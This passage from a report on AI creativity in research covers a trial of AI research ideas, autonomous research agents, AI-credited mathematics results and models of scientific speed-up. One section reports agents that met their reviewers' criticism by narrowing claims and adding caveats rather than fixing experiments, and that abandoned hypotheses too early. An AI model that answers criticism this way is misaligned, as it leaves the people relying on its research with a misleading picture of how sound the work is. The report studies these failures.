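The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, a difference called the ideation-execution gap. The AI ideas also finished below the human ideas on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that could be due to chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the human ideas significantly better on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project are not independent, so the more cautious calculation, which counts projects, is better. The trial therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but it doesn't establish that they were worse than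 the human ideas.

Changes to the experiments explain little of the gap. Researchers made about three changes per project for both kinds of idea. The main difference was that the AI system often proposed studies with many human participants, which were too expensive. In six AI projects, researchers replaced human evaluators with automatic ones. One reviewer had praised a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages, but after the change another reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. The gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six projects.

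The more important cause was probably that reviewers had more evidence. When they read only a proposal, they often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that some methods barely improved on simple alternatives, cost too much to run or had not been compared with earlier work.

Even the novelty score of the AI ideas fell by a point, although the methods had not changed. Some of the novelty that reviewers saw in the proposals apparently disappeared on closer inspection. This also counts against Schapiro and colleagues' suggestion that the gap comes from a trade-off between novelty and practical constraints, because the researchers did not replace novel methods with more practical ones.

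Scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. Among the AI ideas, the proposals that excited reviewers most tended to produce less exciting papers. This is a serious problem for any study that stops at rating proposals, including the survey by Bao and colleagues.

The trial has some weaknesses. Researchers spent less time on the AI ideas than on the human ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113, although reviewers rated the quality of the code the same. Another 23 people signed up but did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The trial covers only one model from 2024 and one kind of research.

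### Agents that do the whole project

Some developers have had AI systems carry out their own ideas and write the papers, then tested the results by submitting them to conferences. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. This is weak evidence because peer review is unreliable. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

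In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked researchers who had written those submissions to review the results. The agents could not have read the answers, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a model for analysing tables can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing and full web access.

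The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with only occasional help from people, for example with a software bug. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, at least as high as their scores for quality, clarity and significance, so originality was not the main weakness.

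The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas. The trouble began when those ideas ran into difficulty:

- *They gave up too early.* The agents rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- *They did not start again.* In the project on tables, the agent tried six approaches in the first 14 hours. When they failed, it argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap".
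- *They responded to criticism with caveats.* The agents had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later found. Instead of redesigning the experiments, the agents narrowed their claims and added qualifications.
- *They left resources unused.* Both agents spent less than half of their budget for model use, even though their own reviews were still negative.

These agents had some of the evaluation that Sutton thinks generative models lack, since their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they didn't use it well. It is unclear how good the evaluation was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites research in which AI reviewers focused less on novelty than experts did.

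Kirgis and colleagues describe part of the failure as a lack of creative problem-solving, but some of them instead blame poor reasoning or a tendency to get stuck on one approach. If either of these other explanations is right, better judgment about when to abandon an experiment might fix the problem without any more creativity.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. No human researcher attempted the same task for comparison. One given six days and the same question might also have failed, since the original authors spent months on their papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The team has released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check its judgment.

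### Laboratory tests and later papers

A laboratory experiment can show that a hypothesis is right even if every expert disliked it. Si and colleagues cite two projects from 2025, by Ghareeb et al. and Gottweis et al., in which AI systems proposed new uses for existing drugs and new targets for treatment. Each team tested only one or two of these proposals in the laboratory.

Such a success is evidence that a system can produce a useful hypothesis, but not of how often it does so or how much it relies on scientists to pick the good ones. For a fair comparison, researchers would randomly assign AI and human hypotheses to laboratories, as Si and colleagues did with computer experiments. But if 20% of human hypotheses and 10% of AI hypotheses were right, they would need to test about 200 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing that many would be very expensive in most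 fields.

A cheaper method is to compare AI proposals with papers that researchers publish later. In *IdeaScientist*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave their system only literature from before 2026 and trained it to propose solutions like those in 2026 papers. They then tested it on problems from 277 other 2026 papers. The system looks for fields that have solved a similar problem and adapts their methods, which is a form of combinatorial creativity.

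This system used a model with 27 billion parameters but scored 5.9% higher overall than an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The result suggests that training and a good procedure can matter more than a stronger model. However, the judge was the same 27-billion-parameter model the system was built on, and models sometimes give higher scores to text in their own style. The target papers also had their results removed, so a match with one would show that researchers had pursued the idea, not that it had worked.

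Citations would show whether other scientists found an idea useful, but they take years to build up. Several participants in the trial by Si and colleagues turned their projects into paper submissions. Someone could eventually compare the citations, though the numbers would be tiny.

### Whether newer or larger models do better

The survey by Bao and colleagues came closest to answering this question. It included Meta's Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion. It collected 25,139 sets of ratings for 26 models, an average of nearly 1,000 per model. If ratings for a model typically vary by about 2 points, that would be enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a point between two sizes.

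Bao and colleagues compare reasoning models with other models but do not report ratings by size. They found that models without extended reasoning proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, while reasoning models covered a wider range. They say that this gain was "not driven solely by parameter counts", which leaves open how much size contributed. Comparing ratings by size would also be flawed, because authors saw only hypotheses chosen to be different from one another, so a model that usually repeated the same idea would have looked better than it was.

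Bao and colleagues report one comparison by model size, which tests judging ideas rather than producing them. They trained several models to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters was right about 61% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter version did no better. This is only one pair of models, and both were trained with the same settings, which may have suited the smaller one. Still, the result gives no sign that size alone makes models better at judging hypotheses.

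Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) reported in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?* that ideas from Claude 2 and GPT-4 were closer to the views of papers' authors than ideas from GPT-3.5 and Gemini. The closer match may reflect better understanding of the papers, but it is not good evidence of greater creativity, because the scientists in the later survey rated ideas like their own as less novel.

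Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software. The new agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones, but it still made no novel contribution and ran experiments that were too small. It spent its whole budget in just over two days. In earlier trial runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had reviewed the literature poorly and written even worse papers. More inference compute therefore improved the work, but the main failures remained.

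None of this isolates the effect of model size, which the developers have not disclosed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which could at least show whether newer models do better research.

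## Discoveries credited to AI in 2025 and 2026

While experts were giving AI research ideas middling ratings, AI systems began to solve open problems in mathematics. These results avoid some weaknesses of the rating studies, because mathematicians had posed the problems long before and can check the answers. But most of the results come from AI companies, which decide how much to publish about their failures and methods.

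### Early claims about Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed thousands of mathematical questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The model had found solutions that others had already published, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs utilisent une IA d’OpenAI pour résoudre un célèbre problème*, so it had done a useful literature search but had not made a discovery.

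In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several more Erdős problems. Software from the company Harmonic then translated them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean could not have revealed this, because it only checks whether a proof is correct. Problem 728 was still open, but it was minor and known methods were enough to solve it.

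A more original proof came from an amateur named Price, who sent GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about a 60-year-old problem. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that the model seems to have used a method new to this kind of problem. It also warns that many AI solutions have turned out to be less original than they first appeared.

Bloom has raised the same concern about a 50-year-old problem that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solved in under an hour. According to The Decoder, he assumes that earlier papers, which the proof did not mention, had a big influence on it.

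### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid has more pairs at certain longer distances. A point in a large grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1, but 8 at √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 puts those 32 neighbours exactly one unit away.

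Each doubling multiplies the number under the root by another prime, such as 5, 13 or 17. The grid must also be wide enough to contain such distances, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*:

pairs ≈ *n*^(1 + *c* / log log *n*)

Here *c* is a constant, and the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and in the 1990s he offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to *n*^(4/3), which is far too high to rule out a counterexample.

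OpenAI tested an internal model on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that was not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed positive δ, which disproved the conjecture.

### How the counterexample works

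The proof generalises Erdős's grid with tools from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers:

1. The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* with whole *a* and *b*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The prime 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) in this system. Choosing between such factors is what produces the extra neighbours in Erdős's grid.
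2. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of richer systems, called number fields, of increasing degree. As the degree rises, the same prime splits into more factors, so the number of choices multiplies without any need for larger primes.
3. The integers of each field form a grid in a space with many dimensions. Projecting part of this grid onto a plane gives the set of points, and the special type of field guarantees that the chosen differences have a length of exactly 1.
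4. The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with the degree, but the number of pairs grows faster.

To see why this is enough, suppose there were 100^*f* points and 110^*f* pairs, where *f* rises with the degree. The number of pairs would then equal the number of points raised to the power log 110 / log 100, or about 1.02, however large *f* is.

The real margin is much smaller. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the proof, and their version gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38. One of the nine, Will Sawin of Princeton University, then tightened every step and reached an exponent of 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026). With that exponent, doubling the number of points adds about 1% to the number of pairs at unit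 distance per point.

Step 4 also requires an infinite sequence of number fields in which certain other quantities do not grow too quickly. Number theorists already knew how to build one from a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich, and others had used such sequences to construct codes and sphere packings. Using fields of ever higher degree to place points in a plane was new.

Sawin explains why people were unlikely to find this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger pieces of it. Every field gives Erdős's old result again, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the size limit fixed and changed the field. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a "very scary dynamic" that often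 fails.

### Attempts and human help

People chose the problem but apparently did not help with the mathematics. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof in one go, and people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Clubic adds that no outside reviewer saw the model's raw output. OpenAI published a 125-page edited summary of the model's reasoning.

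In Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model solved the problem in half of the repeated runs. OpenAI has not released supporting data or disclosed how long the model worked. If the figure is right, the proof was not a rare success among thousands of attempts, but the figure does not cover the other problems in the collection. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, objects that the public doesn't see the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

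### What the mathematicians thought

The nine mathematicians agreed that the result was impressive. Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. Arul Shankar considered it evidence that AI models can have original, ingenious ideas and carry them out.

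They were more divided about what kind of achievement it was. Gowers at first thought that the model had proved the conjecture, and was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Bloom was a little less surprised when he learned that the answer was a counterexample, and less surprised still when he saw that it extended Erdős's own construction. Bubeck himself says, in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

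Bloom lists four things that a person would have needed to do to find it:

- spend a long time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove what Erdős believed
- think that other number fields were worth exploring
- know the relevant number theory well

Few people would have met all four conditions. Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine would have found a counterexample if asked to spend as much time looking for one as the nine spent on the AI proof. Nobody can check this now, but if she is right, the model's advantage was largely that it had broad knowledge and attempted the problem.

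Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes *k* bits, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish the proof, its difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

because an expert without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits of hints means about 1,000 possibilities, while 30 bits means about a billion. For the unit-distance problem, one hint would be to look for a counterexample. A later one would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded.

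Gowers guesses the full set of hints would be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related problem about distances would need a much longer set, because it used several surprising ideas. He admits this is speculation. Researchers could use his measure to study scale by testing whether larger models, given the same inference compute, find proofs that need longer sets of hints, but nobody appears to have tried this.

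In Boden's terms, the result combines two distant fields and explores an existing construction further than anyone had before. It overturned a widely held belief but did not change any rules of geometry or number theory. Shankar noticed that most of the model's published reasoning was an attempt to build a counterexample. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, by contrast, models rarely produced a hypothesis that an effect did not exist. One reason may be that a request for a publishable hypothesis, unlike a conjecture, does not openly prompt a search for a disproof.

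### Google DeepMind's proofs in Lean

IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind system solved nine open Erdős problems, including two that had gone unsolved for 56 years. The system combined language models with Lean, software that checks proofs.

An earlier DeepMind project, which produced candidate solutions to many Erdős problems, shows the value of that check. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites DeepMind's finding that only 13 of 200 graded candidates (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". DeepMind reported that its system had solved four of the problems autonomously. These projects mainly show exploratory creativity, since the systems looked within existing mathematics for answers to other people's questions.

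### OpenAI's larger releases

In August, OpenAI announced ten results from an internal version of its model Astra, in subjects including sphere packing, group theory and the theory of computation. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated each one into Lean. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

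A much larger release followed on 6 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI gave its agents 4,000 problems and claimed to have solved at least 372 of them, or about 9%, in more than 700 papers. The average solution used as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

This release is better evidence than a single success because OpenAI stated how many problems it had tried. But it did not say which ones the agents had failed to solve. Only 127 of the 372 solved problems came with code that a computer could check, and OpenAI published the agents' reasoning for only ten. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, so mathematicians will probably need years to understand them.

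One of OpenAI's October results concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*^3 steps. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25.

*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and two colleagues, 2026) explains the proof and replaces part of it with a different tool. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) mentions two more independent preprints that reach the same exponent. None of these had passed peer review at the time, but it would be surprising if several teams had worked through the argument and all missed a serious error.

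### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September, OpenAI released what it called a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which its agents took 88 hours to produce. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions, and it is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, probably the most famous open questions in mathematics. Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* that the agents' work followed earlier human research, which makes it harder to say how much of the discovery belongs to AI.

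The proof came with Lean code, but a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the code does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code probably contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. There is good reason to think the problem is solved, but mathematicians still lack a readable argument that they can match to the verified code. Without one, it is hard to judge how original the main idea is.

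OpenAI has been more secretive about its claim to have solved part of another Millennium Prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. It announced the proof on 26 October but did not publish it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page manuscript and says it wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

Shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medallists published an open letter about how AI companies use open problems to test their models. They warned that this could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter.

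### A result that nobody had asked for

On 24 November, OpenAI published a second paper on matrix multiplication. It claims that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4, so the October result would be the best possible. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the prospect of proving any limit above 2 surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2, so at most one of the two claims can be right.

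The proof goes through a problem that seems unrelated, which is to check whether a list contains any duplicates:

1. Any circuit of simple logic gates that checks a list for duplicates must have at least a certain number of gates.
2. A method for multiplying matrices with an exponent below 9/4 would make it possible to compress many such circuits into one.
3. The compressed circuit would have fewer gates than step 1 allows, so no such method exists.

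Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that the proof implies that the number of gates must grow faster than the length of the list. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* gives the minimum as *n*(log *n*)^*a* gates for a list of length *n*, where *a* is some positive number. For comparable problems on general circuits, researchers had previously proved only minimums that grow in proportion to *n*. Williams said that such questions had been close to a "black hole" for research since the early 1970s.

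*New Scientist* reported the finding on 4 December, and Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) summarises that article. Zamir thinks the circuit result could be more important than everything OpenAI had solved before. The result bears on the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He said the chance of someone settling that question one day might have risen from 1% to 5%. Williams called the method a completely new framework for thinking about the limits of computation, although he could not yet explain exactly how it works.

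The result still needs confirmation. Lean checked only a version of the matrix theorem that excludes division, and did not fully check the circuit result. Zamir is confident that the remaining step is correct, but a separate preprint on that step, posted on 4 December, has not been peer reviewed.

If the proof holds, it is the best candidate so far for an AI result that goes beyond combining known ideas. It is also a clear example of a missing part of full creativity, because the model seems to have produced a major result without flagging its importance, and two people had to recognise it. The paper treats the circuit limit as a step towards the matrix theorem, and OpenAI did not announce it separately. Zamir doesn't know whether anyone at the company read the paper closely before publishing it.

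### Quantum gravity

Outside mathematics, the evidence is thinner and harder to check. In November 2026, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, by Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, proposed a way to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity in empty space. IO+ reports that he worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens, and that OpenAI supplied the computing power.

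The preprint derives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, including a known correction, and recovers Einstein's equations as an approximation. Any theory of quantum gravity should probably do both, so these are useful checks. But physicists already knew these results, and a wrong theory could reproduce them too, especially if its developers had them in mind while working on it.

The response was mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems he attributed to the use of AI, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the work a "publicity stunt". Since a physicist worked with the model throughout, the preprint can't show what the model would have done alone. The work could eventually count as transformational if it changed how physicists think about gravity, but it is much too early to say that it will.

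IO+ also describes a smaller success in historical research. GPT-6.2 Astra identified a French aristocrat as the probable author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, and the historian Mark Humphries confirmed the match by comparing handwriting and descriptions of the journey. Humphries chose the question, and the model found and connected obscure sources, much as in the better Erdős solutions.

### Newer models and larger models

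AI systems went from finding existing solutions to disproving a famous conjecture in about seven months. Newer models are clearly better at this work, but none of these cases isolates the effect of model size, and OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of its models.

A fairer comparison would give several models the same open problems and an equal budget, but it would need more than a handful of successes. If four equally capable models solved two problems between them, the same model would solve both about a quarter of the time by chance.

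Older models have since repeated some of the discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved that non-sofic groups exist, which was one of Astra's ten August results. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* cites a *PNAS* study in which GPT-5.5 Pro reproduced the unit-distance result in eight attempts. Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians, had already tried that model when he wrote his comments in May.

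*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) ran many copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the unit-distance problem without internet access. The software passed partial results and failed attempts from one round to the next. After 15 rounds it had a 22-page draft with the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. Search and inference compute can therefore plausibly replace some of the advantage of a stronger model.

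These repetitions were easier than the original discoveries because the people who ran them already knew that the problems were solvable and which ones to pick out of thousands. Even so, some models could apparently have made these discoveries earlier if someone had asked the right question and paid for enough attempts. The date of an AI discovery is therefore a poor guide to when models became capable of it.

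### How far the cases go beyond recombination

The table classifies the main cases by Boden's types. "At least exploratory" means that the work solved new problems within existing mathematics, but that outsiders have not yet assessed most of the ideas behind it.

| Case | Who chose the problem | What is known about attempts | Checks so far | Type of creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős, then OpenAI | Half of repeated runs succeeded, according to OpenAI | Nine outside mathematicians | Combinatorial and exploratory |
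| Nine Erdős problems | Erdős, then Google DeepMind | In an earlier project, 13 of 200 graded candidates were correct | Lean | Mainly exploratory |
| Ten results from Astra | OpenAI, from known open problems | Other major problems defeated the model | Lean | At least exploratory |
| October release | OpenAI, from known open problems | At least 372 of 4,000 problems solved | Code for 127 problems | At least exploratory |
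| Navier–Stokes | Already a Millennium Prize problem | 88 hours of work by agents | Lean code that does not match the paper | Unclear |
| Circuit limit | Nobody; it was a step in another proof | Unknown | Two outside experts; no peer review | Possibly transformational |
| Quantum gravity | A physicist | About 400 million tokens | Agreement with known formulas | Unclear, and shared with a physicist |

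The strongest cases show that AI systems can connect distant fields and follow an unpromising idea much further than most people would. Much good mathematics consists of the same thing, so it would be wrong to dismiss this as mere recombination. No confirmed result yet shows Galois-style creativity, the invention of concepts that reorganise a field. The new framework that Williams sees in the circuit proof might prove to be the first example once people understand it.

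No system in these cases chose an important question for itself. The circuit limit comes closest, because the model arrived at it while working on another problem, but it was a step toward solving that problem. OpenAI said in May that people choose the problems that matter. Gowers expects this to change, and guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

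### Why mathematics leads

Mathematics suits current AI systems because a computer can check many of the answers, which helps with both search and reinforcement learning. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason models improved at math so quickly.

Mathematicians have also written down their open problems, so companies don't need a system that can find good questions. Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. Working through lists is most effective where a clever argument is enough. In Litt's own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many researchers spend years developing a theory rather than solving separate problems, and in May he described AI's impact there as minimal.

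The literature may also contain many missed connections. Litt thinks specialisation has kept mathematicians from finding some good results, because people who work on a problem often don't know the tools that would solve it. A model trained on a broad literature has an obvious advantage here. Other sciences must have missed connections too, but a model can seldom confirm one by reasoning alone. For example, a proposed link between a drug and a disease remains a hypothesis until someone runs the experiment.

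## How more creative AI would change the pace of science

How much a field would gain from more creative AI depends largely on how long ideas in that field take to test. Such AI could produce ideas faster, raise the share of ideas that succeed, or open new fields, and these would affect the pace of discovery very differently.

### A worked model

Suppose a researcher needs 1 unit of time to come up with an idea and 4 units to test it, and one idea in ten succeeds. The earlier formula for the average cost of a success also works for time:

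time per success = (time per idea + time per test) / success rate = (1 + 4) / 0.1 = 50

| Change | Time per success | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1 |
| Ideas take no time | 40 | 1.25 times |
| Success rate doubles | 25 | 2 times |
| Both | 20 | 2.5 times |

Making ideas free to generate helps little because the researcher still spends 40 units on tests for each success, and 36 of those units go to testing ideas that fail. A higher success rate removes many of those failed tests.

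The result depends heavily on how long a test takes:

| Time per test | Time per success | Gain from free ideas | Gain from doubling the success rate | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, such as a proof checker | 10.1 | 101 times | 2 times | 202 times |
| 4 | 50 | 1.25 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 99, such as a long clinical trial | 1,000 | 1.01 times | 2 times | 2.02 times |

If larger models only produced ideas faster, they would transform mathematics but hardly affect medicine, whereas raising the success rate would help every field equally. Mathematics may not fit the top row for long, though. Mathematicians will probably need years to understand the papers OpenAI released in October, so testing a proof is no longer quick if it includes understanding it.

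Opening a new field can change both the time per test and the success rate in the model. A new instrument that cut the time per test from 4 units to 1 would reduce the time per success to 20 units, the same as generating ideas instantly and doubling the success rate. A young field may also have many easy problems, which raises the success rate for a while. These gains can take a long time to arrive, as they did with Galois's group theory.

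### The limit set by the slowest stage

Suppose one stage takes a share *s* of the total time, and AI makes everything else *k* times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. Testing takes 80% of the time in the worked model, so generating ideas faster can alone give a speed-up of at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Even if every idea were perfect and took no time to generate, each would still need one test. A success would then take 4 units, 12.5 times faster than before, and any further gain would have to come from shorter tests or more tests at once.

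Running more tests at once has a limit too. With enough laboratories, almost every round of tests would include a success, but each round would still take 4 units. A cure that needs five discoveries, each building on the one before, would take at least 20 units, however many laboratories there are.

In some laboratories, one person thinks up new ideas while another tests them. Testing then limits the pace, and producing ideas effortlessly adds nothing unless someone can pick out the better ones. Suppose a screening method passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 ideas, 10 of them good, it would pass 8 good ones and 18 bad ones. Testing those 26 at 4 units each takes 104 units, or 13 per success. If each of the 100 ideas also took 1 unit to produce, the total would be 25.5 units per success. Effortless ideas therefore help much more when someone can judge them well. The AI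 models that Sinhahajari and colleagues tested as judges often disagreed with experts, so they probably can't do this well enough yet.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Many economic models treat long-run growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort and research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. Effort had risen greatly while productivity had fallen sharply, and growth continued only because the extra effort made up for the decline. By the time of the study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in chips fell by 7% a year, which halves it about every ten years (quoted in the blog Conversable Economist,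 2020).

At that rate, AI that doubled research productivity once would offset only about a decade of decline. For science to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep improving, or open new fields faster than good ideas run out in existing ones.

The decline in research productivity looks worse than some people would expect because it is measured in percentage growth. Going from 100 to 110 is a 10% gain, while going from 1,000 to 1,050 is a 5% gain, even though the second increase is five times as large. A chip researcher today could therefore contribute more in absolute terms than one in 1970 and still count as less productive.

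### Searching through combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe research as a search through combinations that are too numerous for people to try. Thirty ideas can be combined in more than a billion ways. They divide the search into four stages, with drug discovery as their main example:

1. *Question.* Scientists notice that no known drug acts on a malfunctioning protein.
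2. *Idea.* They combine existing knowledge to work out what kind of molecule might bind to it.
3. *Design.* They generate particular molecules to try.
4. *Testing.* They find out whether a molecule binds.

They then calculate scientific productivity by multiplying together the productivity of the four stages. Under this formula, doubling productivity in any one stage doubles the total. This is more optimistic than the worked model, where generating ideas faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of at most 1.25. The results differ because they assume a team always has enough scientists to run every test it needs, so ideas never wait to be tested. Elsewhere, they stress that slow stages can hold back the whole process.

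AI has helped most with design so far. Agrawal and his co-authors report Hassabis's three conditions for a problem that suits AI: a huge number of combinations, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data. Questions and ideas rarely meet the last two. Even where all three hold, testing can become the bottleneck. An AI system called GNoME examined more than two million possible crystals and predicted that 380,000 would be stable. A laboratory that made one a day would need over a thousand years to make them all. After Google DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting the shapes of proteins, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret the predictions.

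Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to remain necessary for deciding which questions matter, which few combinations deserve attention and what a result means. They treat this as an assumption for the next ten years or so and don't rule out AI learning it eventually. They argue partly that people know more than they can put into words, but concede that a neural network might learn such knowledge from examples. They also note that AI quickly caught up on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which they, like Zahavy, count as abduction. Leading models scored no more than about 9% in early 2024, and one reached 87.5% by the end of that year.

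### Amodei's compressed century

In 2024, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can direct experiments and can run as millions of copies. The 5 to 10 years start only once such a system exists. His argument goes as follows:

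1. About one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology.
2. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend on skill.
3. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
4. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.
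5. Many more talented, creative researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, and powerful AI would supply them.

The evidence for steps 2 and 3 is weaker than it looks because it comes from successes. In the 1980s CRISPR was one odd feature of bacteria among many, and nobody knows how many equally promising leads would have produced nothing useful. People who make several discoveries may also owe some of them to better funding and equipment. Agrawal and his co-authors add that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, and that optimism helps them raise money.

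Amodei lists five limits himself:

- cells, animals and equipment work at their own speed
- some questions lack the data to answer them
- some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, institutions and habits slow things down
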